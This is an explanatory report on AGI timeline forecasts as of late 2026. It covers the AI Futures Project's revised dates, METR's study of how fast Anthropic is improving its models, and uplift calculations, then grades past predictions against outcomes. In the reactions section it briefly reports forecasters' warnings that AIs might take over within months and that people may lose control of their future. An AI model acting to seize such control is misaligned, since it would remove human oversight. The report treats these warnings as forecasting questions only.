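When the AI Futures Project published its new model in December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to move his dates earlier within a few months. He and Lifland both did so in April 2026. By November, they and their colleague Brendan Halstead all thought AI would probably take over AI research in 2027.

The table gives their medians for the Automated Coder (AC), which would let a company do without human programmers, and for the harder Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which would let it do without human researchers.

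| | AC, early 2026 | AC, April | AC, August | SAR, before November | SAR, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | End of 2028 | 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | About 2030 | 2027 |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | – | 2027 |

### April: faster doublings and better coding agents

The April changes came mostly from METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both forecasters had estimated that the horizon doubled about every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

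Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. A fair part of his revision therefore came from his judgement of one model rather than from the trend.

Coding agents had also become much more popular. Annualized revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, had passed $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release. Some company researchers whom the forecasters respected also kept predicting automated AI research even sooner than the forecasters did. The forecasters gave these predictions only a little weight. They counted them at all because, if nobody at the companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

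The group also calculated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which would put the Automated Coder in 2028. A good objection, raised in a discussion in the newsletter Second Thoughts, is that this figure came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group's own estimate of uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up work, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. This shortfall mattered more than the others because the scenario's later events all depend on AI speeding up AI research.

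### August: forecasting from uplift

In August the group began to use uplift directly. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* identifies two weaknesses in forecasting from the time horizon. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how much its doublings will speed up.

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the new method extrapolates the excess over 1. If today's uplift is *u*₀ and the excess doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months the uplift is

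$$u(t) = 1 + (u_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}$$

and it reaches a threshold *U* after

$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u_0-1}$$

months. Suppose that uplift is 1.7 and its excess doubles every five months. The excess grows from 0.7 to 1.4 after five months and 2.8 after ten, so the uplift is then 3.8, and it passes 5 after about 13 months.

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a coding uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20 for the Automated Coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the method gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

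| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | April 2030 |
| The excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| The threshold is 32 | September 2028 |

The update discusses all of these values. The 4 comes from an April survey of Anthropic's staff. The 1.04 is the low end of the range in a METR study, which found that AI sped programmers up by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought those results were too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. The group's full model gives a threshold of 32 in the median case.

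Even a very large disagreement about present uplift moves the date by less than three years. The doubling time is harder to estimate. Anthropic's employees had reported that their coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the later figure, was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

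Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate the excess by the same factor, the starting point is wrong but the doubling time is still right. The method fails if the exaggeration grows over time, which seems possible at a company where everyone is excited about the newest model.

The update also added a method based on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging, though the methods were not fully independent because the same people chose the inputs for all three. Their overall forecasts also still covered a very wide range of dates. Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

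### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Uplift surveys measure how fast employees feel they are working. On 5 November, METR published a study of whether Anthropic's models were actually improving faster. METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, an effort that Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

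METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, how much code employees produced, and the company's spending on its own AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the full list and METR's main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement).

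The main published measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the scores of Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence they had seen, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Their estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

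Unreleased models affected the result. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz points out that a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change of pace before or after it, can still explain the data for public models alone. Anthropic had itself published estimates of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5 and at least 1.5 with Opus 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 estimate because it includes the newer models.

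METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mostly helped people with their research and made few important contributions entirely on its own. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in that finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as more data came in.

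The choice of baseline is the weakest point in the public evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, which would make 1.9 too high, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

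### What Anthropic removed

Readers can't settle this for themselves, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to fit the evidence together.

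Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster too. He agreed with many of the conclusions, but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report with the company's own analysis.

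Anthropic has incentives both to overstate and to understate how much AI is speeding up its progress. Investors like fast progress, and the company was about to sell shares to the public, possibly in the largest offering ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research.

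In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested calling it "about two", which seems fair. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

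### From twice the pace to a factor of 1.7

Five days after METR's study, the AI Futures Project published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues took METR's results to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Simple arithmetic gives about the same number. A pace of 1.9 times the old one is a 90% increase, and AI's 80% share of that increase is 72%, which gives a factor of 1.72. If the causes multiply rather than add, the factor is 1.9 to the power 0.8, or 1.67.

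The starting figure matters much more than the choice between adding and multiplying, which barely changes the result. METR's low value of 1.3 gives an AI contribution of 1.24, its high value of 3 gives 2.6, and the figure of 1.4 for all developers gives 1.32. That last result is just above the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt, by Mowshowitz's account, had expected in 2026. How surprising METR's study is therefore depends mostly on whether Anthropic's own past is the right baseline.

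A 1.7-fold increase in the pace of progress is also a much bigger claim than a 1.7-fold uplift for employees. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster the researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace. She works at METR but had no part in the study and saw only the public version.

Progress comes partly from more training compute, and compute growth had not sped up, so better algorithms have to provide all of the acceleration. If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allowed a range of two to three times.

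Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In the simple model she used, the speed of discovery is proportional to

$$\sqrt{L \times E}$$

where *L* is the amount of research labour and *E* the computing power for experiments. With *E* unchanged, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. And because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, AI has to help more and more just to hold the new pace. Cotra ended up with an uplift of perhaps ten, though she called this very uncertain.

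In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff had estimated their own uplift at about 12, and Cotra noticed how well this matched. The match depends on using the square root, which gives labour and experiments equal weight. If labour counts for 60% and experiments for 40%, the range of four to nine becomes three to six, and with the weights reversed it becomes six to sixteen. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's.

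Earlier surveys have the same problem. The median researcher reported an uplift of 2 with Opus 4.6 in February, and the average for Mythos Preview was 4. Todd doubted the size of these figures in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* because software engineers in a METR experiment had greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. In May METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a small survey whose question framing could affect the answers. In July METR published an argument by Thomas Kwa based on the amount of code merged rather than on opinions. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, which under standard economic assumptions implied an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone.

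### The forecast of 10 November

Lifland and colleagues concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AGI, which they defined as AI better than top human experts at virtually every task, would arrive before 2028. They named METR's study as the largest single reason. They calculated from it that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the same measure had been far behind earlier in the year.

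They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
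| A simple model by Davidson, if better software alone can sustain acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they draw heavily on data about one company. If Anthropic's index overstates the company's recent progress, several of the predicted dates will be too early.

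For the last row, the group kept only the runs of its model that matched METR's estimate and looked at when the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in them. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three, fewer than 4% of runs had reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May made the dates later, because growth is then less steep than in a typical run that reaches 1.7.

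A 4% chance is odds of 24 to 1 against. Someone who trusted the model would need evidence 24 times as likely if the speed-up was at least 1.7 as if it was smaller, just to bring those odds to even. METR's study can hardly be that strong, since METR would not be surprised by an overall figure of 1.3. The forecasters did not trust the model that much. They took the result as a sign that the model was wrong and looked for the mistake, without reaching a firm conclusion. That is reasonable, but it is also a reason to give little weight to the February date, which comes from the same model and is harder to defend than the simpler extrapolations.

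### Will the speed-up feed itself?

Cotra wrote that if acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In a milder example, AI progress starts at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again each time AI makes as much progress as it used to make in two years. The first two years' worth of progress would then take 12 months, the next six months, the next three and so on, so infinitely many of these steps would fit into 24 months. If the pace stayed at double instead, 24 months would bring four years' worth of progress.

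If METR's estimate is right, the pace rose, but one faster year can't show that it will keep rising. Whether it does depends, as in Davidson's model, on whether AI adds to research faster than new ideas become harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham that METR published in July, discusses a paper that models these two effects. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, progress from better research taste alone sped up in only 38% of runs.

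Ramez Naam questions what benchmarks measure. His 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's own research tasks suggests that AI was still far from replacing researchers. This doesn't contradict METR, since the two looked at different companies and METR measured progress on tidy tasks. But Naam's figure is a reason to doubt that extending the index's trend in a straight line leads to an AI that can run a research programme. METR also lists the index's focus on easily verified tasks among the reasons its estimate might be too high. However, it saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index sometimes understated the models' real-world effects.

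Other forecasters responded within days:

- Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation from which METR grew, said in a podcast with Dwarkesh Patel that very rapid progress was close and that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months.
- Patel, who in 2025 had put AI that learns on the job in 2032, also shortened his timeline.
- Lifland wrote that he was worried people might no longer control their future within 3 to 12 months.
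- Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's ratings of its own research and got AI leading the work by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.
- Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Christiano's warning can't be scored as a forecast because Mowshowitz's survey of these reactions gives no probability for it. Mowshowitz warned that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case when it was only a serious possibility. Even Aschenbrenner, in a letter to his investors later that month, put superintelligence in 2028.

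### Panels that expect AGI later

Earlier in the year, larger groups had predicted much later dates. In February, the median prediction of 59 AI safety leaders was 2033. In April and May, the median was 2050 for the experts on the LEAP panel and 2047 for its superforecasters, both assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

The gap is even larger when expressed as probabilities, because LEAP's experts and the AI Futures Project appear to give similar chances to deadlines 23 years apart. The median LEAP expert gave AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, once the chance that it never arrives this century is included. The AI Futures Project gave its version of AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

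Different definitions explain some of the gap. LEAP's AGI has to be on sale below a price limit, and most of the panel has to agree that it exists, whereas the AI Futures Project counts a system that a company has built but not released. However, LEAP's definition requires only the skill of a 90th-percentile professional, while the AI Futures definition requires that of top experts. Even if AGI went on sale a few years after it was built, most of the gap would remain unexplained.

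None of these people had seen METR's study when they answered, and some might have given earlier dates if they had. The safety leaders are also self-selected, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on its risks. LEAP includes people with less of a stake in early dates, but it is harder to know how many of its members had looked closely at what was happening inside the companies.

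### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project's dates apply only if development goes as fast as technically possible, which was no longer safe to assume by November. OpenAI had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and in September it announced a broader pause in training its most capable models. On 12 September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, and President Trump did not.

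A pause of a few weeks at one company barely changes such a forecast, because researchers can keep working on ideas, suppliers keep delivering chips, and another company may take the lead. A long pause across the industry would matter much more. Suppose a forecaster gives the Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without an industry slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. The possibility of a slowdown moves her forecast from above 50% to below it, although her view of the technology hasn't changed.

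The forecast by Lifland and colleagues excludes only a "substantial" deliberate slowdown, and it is unclear how long or widespread a pause would have to be to count. They also call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe. If governments and companies take this advice, the forecast cannot be tested.

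## How the predictions have fared, and the dispute over whether AGI has arrived

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI in 2030 yet, but many people who make such forecasts have also made predictions about test scores, revenues and other outcomes that can now be checked. Panels of forecasters mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, while some well-known company leaders expected it to change work faster than it did.

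Several groups have compared forecasts with outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 2022 tournament, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people run by the website AI Digest. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports LEAP's first forecasts. In October 2026 Todd, who sits on that panel, checked some of its forecasts and his own. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades statements by famous people and uses AI models to check the verdicts.

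A reader graded Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), and Kokotajlo reviewed it himself in an interview with Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). His group, the AI Futures Project, graded his later scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

In the table, FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check, SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software faults to repair, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. Revenues are annualized, which means they project a recent month or quarter over a full year.

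| Forecaster | Date | Prediction | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | August 2021 | 35 statements about 2022–2024 | 19 right, 9 partly right, 7 wrong | *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* |
| 2022 tournament | 2022 | The most expensive training run of 2030 will cost $100–180 million | Costs passed $100 million in 2023 | Collier |
| 2022 tournament | 2022 | AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
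| Musk | 2024 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematics problem around 2054 | OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026, still unconfirmed | Todd |
| AI Digest's respondents | Around the start of 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| AI Digest's respondents | Around the start of 2025 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
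| AI Digest's respondents | Around the start of 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together earn $16 billion by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| Altman | January 2025 | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in 2025 | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | A dated scenario | About 65% of its pace in 2025, or 70–90% by a count of August 2026 | AI Futures Project; *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* |
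| LEAP's experts | 2025 | 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | Murphy and colleagues; Todd |
| Todd | After joining LEAP in August 2025 | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average | 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
| LEAP's experts | Spring 2026 | An 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Forecasting Research Institute |
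| Superforecasters | – | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Todd |

The tournament's forecast of training costs was one of its least accurate. Its experts began with much higher figures than the superforecasters but lowered them after discussion, which made their forecasts less accurate. Participants had argued that the largest training runs had cost about $10 million for several years, that companies were cutting costs, and that better algorithms would offset the cost of larger models.

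### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, "What 2026 Looks Like", was right more often about 2022 than about the two years after it. An outside reader judged 7 of 9 statements correct for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The exact counts mean little, because he spent only about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Some of the correct predictions were specific, however. For example, Kokotajlo expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and xAI trained Grok-2 that year with about 3 × 10²⁵.

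His worst errors were about society and industry. He expected new factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He also expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political camps with their own technology. In the interview with Collier, he accepts that he was probably wrong about propaganda, though he thinks its effects are hard to measure. He expected companies to build agents by training language models on games, but they used mathematics, coding and web research. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he had predicted.

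This is an impressive record for an essay written a year before ChatGPT. But people still read the essay partly because its predictions turned out well, and nobody has collected the failed scenarios from 2021. The record is good evidence that Kokotajlo understood where language models were going, but weaker evidence that writing scenarios is a good way to forecast.

*AI 2027*'s grade depends heavily on how the results are averaged. The group compared each measure's rate of progress with the scenario's. Averaging by category gave 58–66% of the predicted pace for 2025. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The group preferred the lower figure because it thought computing power deserved less weight.

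The separate results varied widely:

- The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months late.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario, but 0.66 times as fast as on the mistaken graph the group had published.
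- The leading American company was zero to two months ahead of its rivals, by the authors' estimate, instead of three to nine.

By August 2026 the estimate had risen to 70–90%. AI catching up with the scenario explains only part of the rise, because the authors had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, where progress had been slow. Some newer results were well ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company. But China had not merged its AI projects by the middle of the year, and the leading companies had not secured their systems as well as the scenario predicted. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* identifies public attention to AI as the scenario's largest error, though the authors suspect that they chose a poor survey to measure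 it.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts three of the main predictions in Aschenbrenner's essays as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to judge. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade.

### How far almost everyone underestimated AI

Todd concludes that almost everyone, himself included, underestimated AI progress in the 18 months before October 2026. Critics had accused him of believing company hype when he wrote his March 2025 article on AGI by 2030. On LEAP, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts, but AI reached 40% a year early.

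He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether it would stay fast, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A move from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem, and so does a move from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a two-point gain at the bottom of the scale and expects another two points next time will be too cautious.

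The revenue figures support him. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue above $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the next three months. AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, even though many expected it to double or triple. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but tripling the correct one would still have given only about $19 billion.

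"Almost everyone" is too strong for the benchmarks, however. AI Digest's respondents were nearly exact on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, where they predicted a score of 1.1 and the best result was 1.13. They predicted too low a score on a cybersecurity test (62%, against an actual 82%) and too high a score on SWE-bench Verified. The respondents expected much faster progress than the general public, since half of them thought HLMI would arrive by 2030. Todd's conclusion fits LEAP and the superforecasters better than it fits AI enthusiasts. AI Digest's survey also ended with 2025, before some of the largest gains Todd describes.

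One of his smaller examples is weak. He reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the real figure was 5.7%. According to Murphy and colleagues, the forecasters had seen an estimate of 2% for late 2024, which the researchers who produced it later replaced with a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. The 2025 figure falls within that range for 2024, so the forecasters may simply have had bad data.

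FrontierMath also changed in June 2026, when Epoch AI published a version that fixed errors affecting 42% of the problems, so some of the rise to 94% may come from the corrections. Even so, the panel's forecast was still too low, since its median expert had expected a score of 75% four years later.

Most of the measures Todd chose track a fast-growing quantity, so a forecaster who slightly underestimates its growth will be wrong about all of them in the same direction. The forecasts in his article were informal, and he decided afterwards how to count them. He does report where slow forecasts did well. He and most other forecasters had expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there were none.

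Participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as machines actually removed. Researchers' forecasts of AI progress have not always been too slow. After ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 milestones and judged them "just right" overall.

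### Predictions that came too early

Amodei's forecast about code was specific enough to be proven wrong, and Musk's had a clear deadline, though "smarter than any human" has no agreed test. Altman's is harder to judge because his January 2025 blog post said only that agents "may" join the workforce that year, and he could argue that coding agents did. *AI 2027* similarly describes the AIs of 2025 as working more like employees, and AI Futures Project graded that passage as fairly accurate. One grader looked for agents across the workforce, while the other looked mainly at programmers.

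AI Forecast Ledger had settled only five predictions by September 2026 and counted four as missed. It collects the most prominent claims, so this 80% failure rate does not represent AI forecasts in general. Less famous people were also too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025. The best model scored 37.2%.

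Todd advises reading company leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months. At the upper end, that triples the wait, which makes little difference for a new coding tool but turns a two-year AGI forecast into a six-year one. Musk gave his forecast about 20 months to come true, so if that were also tripled, it couldn't fail until 2029.

### The mathematics problem expected in 2054

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 were probably wrong by decades about AI's progress in mathematics. Their median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians had not formally validated it by late October, and Todd expects validation could take several years. OpenAI said in October that its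 AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

Whether the 2054 forecast was too late doesn't depend on this one proof. If even a few of the other results are as important as the company claims, AI has already done something close to what the survey described. If reviewers find a serious gap in each of the most famous proofs, the researchers can say that AI hasn't solved a Millennium problem, but 2054 would still look far too late.

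Forecasters with earlier dates also underestimated how quickly this would happen. Todd gave it a 7% chance by December 2027. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially with one, by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave less than 30%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, came much closer in July 2025 with a forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

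Two of the survey's answers seem inconsistent. The same respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better than human workers by 2042, twelve years before their date for this single task. Both answers could be right, because human workers haven't solved these problems either, so HLMI might not require solving them. But the respondents may have expected mathematical genius to be the last thing machines would learn. If so, they had the order wrong, because there are already claims of proofs by AI, while AI still can't run a café.

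### From good test forecasts to good AGI forecasts

The 2022 tournament gives some support to the idea that the forecasters who best predicted AI test results deserve more trust on AGI dates. On its three language benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. The experts also expected advanced AI sooner, with a median date of 2046, compared with 2060 for the superforecasters.

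Suppose someone trusted the two groups equally in 2022. If the four results count as one surprise, they favour the experts by 24.6 to 9.7, or about 2.5 to 1, so that person should now put about 72% of their trust in the experts. The results are far from independent, since the same improvement in language models raised all four, so multiplying the ratios for the separate questions, which gives about 65 to 1, overstates the evidence. The ratio of 2.5 to 1 is closer to the truth, and it supports only a moderate move toward the earlier date.

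Other evidence is less encouraging. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 tournament questions that had resolved, including those on climate and weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no relation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks. This evidence is indirect, because those estimates concern catastrophes, not AGI dates.

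AI Digest's survey offers a more direct test. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 made slightly less accurate predictions about 2025 than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance. Because 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, the comparison can't show how someone who expects AGI in 2080 would have done.

People can predict very different dates for AGI while expecting the same test scores, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, whose disagreement is largely about how closely benchmarks track progress toward AGI. A correct forecast of FrontierMath scores therefore can't show which of them is right about AGI.

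Individual participants in the tournament also failed to beat a simple program that extended recent trends. Extending trends can therefore help predict next year's benchmark scores, but forecasting AGI also requires knowing where on the trend AGI would arrive, and test results don't show where that is.

Kokotajlo is cautious about his own record for a similar reason. He told Collier that the 2021 essay should carry some weight, "but not infinite". It covered the steps from predicting text to chatbots, written reasoning and agents. *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more changes in the technology, including AI taking over AI research, and nobody has experience of those changes.

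### Why tests can fall while jobs barely change

Companies find it easiest to train AI on work that a computer can check. In 2025 that training improved AI's performance on messier work less than the industry had hoped. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* traces the hope to earlier training of AI to follow instructions, which had helped with almost every kind of request. Benchmarks need answers that someone can grade, so they tend to contain the kinds of tasks on which AI improves fastest.

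Jobs also combine many tasks. If an AI gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time and can't notice its mistakes, it completes the job only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Raising the rate for each step to 99% lifts this to 82%. A small gain on a test can therefore matter a great deal at work, but only once reliability is already high. Until then, an employer needs someone to check the results, which may take nearly as long as doing the work.

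As Patel says in a remark quoted by Epoch AI, models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. The best evidence against this is revenue, which grew faster than either group predicted. But revenue of $100 billion a year is still only half a percent of Erdil's $20 trillion figure for remote work.

### The Metaculus conditions, one by one

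If AGI has already arrived, it should meet the most detailed public definitions, which are those in the Metaculus questions. Neither question had resolved by late July 2026, and AI Forecast Ledger still listed the easier one as pending on 4 September.

For "weakly general AI":

- *A Turing test of the Loebner Silver type:* not met. Jones and Bergen found in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. That suggests a model could pass, but the Loebner competition no longer runs and nobody has arranged an accepted substitute.
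- *90% on Winograd schemas:* met. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, who include Marcus, report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that systems had passed 90% by 2019. Those systems had extra training for the task, but current models no longer need it.
- *The 75th percentile in SAT mathematics:* met on the score. OpenAI put GPT-4 at about the 89th percentile in 2023. The question also allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more.
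- *All 24 rooms of* Montezuma's Revenge *in under 100 hours:* not met. Specialized programs have finished the game's first level, but with far more practice, and no general system has publicly met the limit.

For the "first general AI system":

- *A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio:* not met. Expert judges have much more time here to look for weaknesses, so the five-minute result says little about it.
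- *The model Ferrari:* not met. No general system has publicly assembled the car from its instructions.
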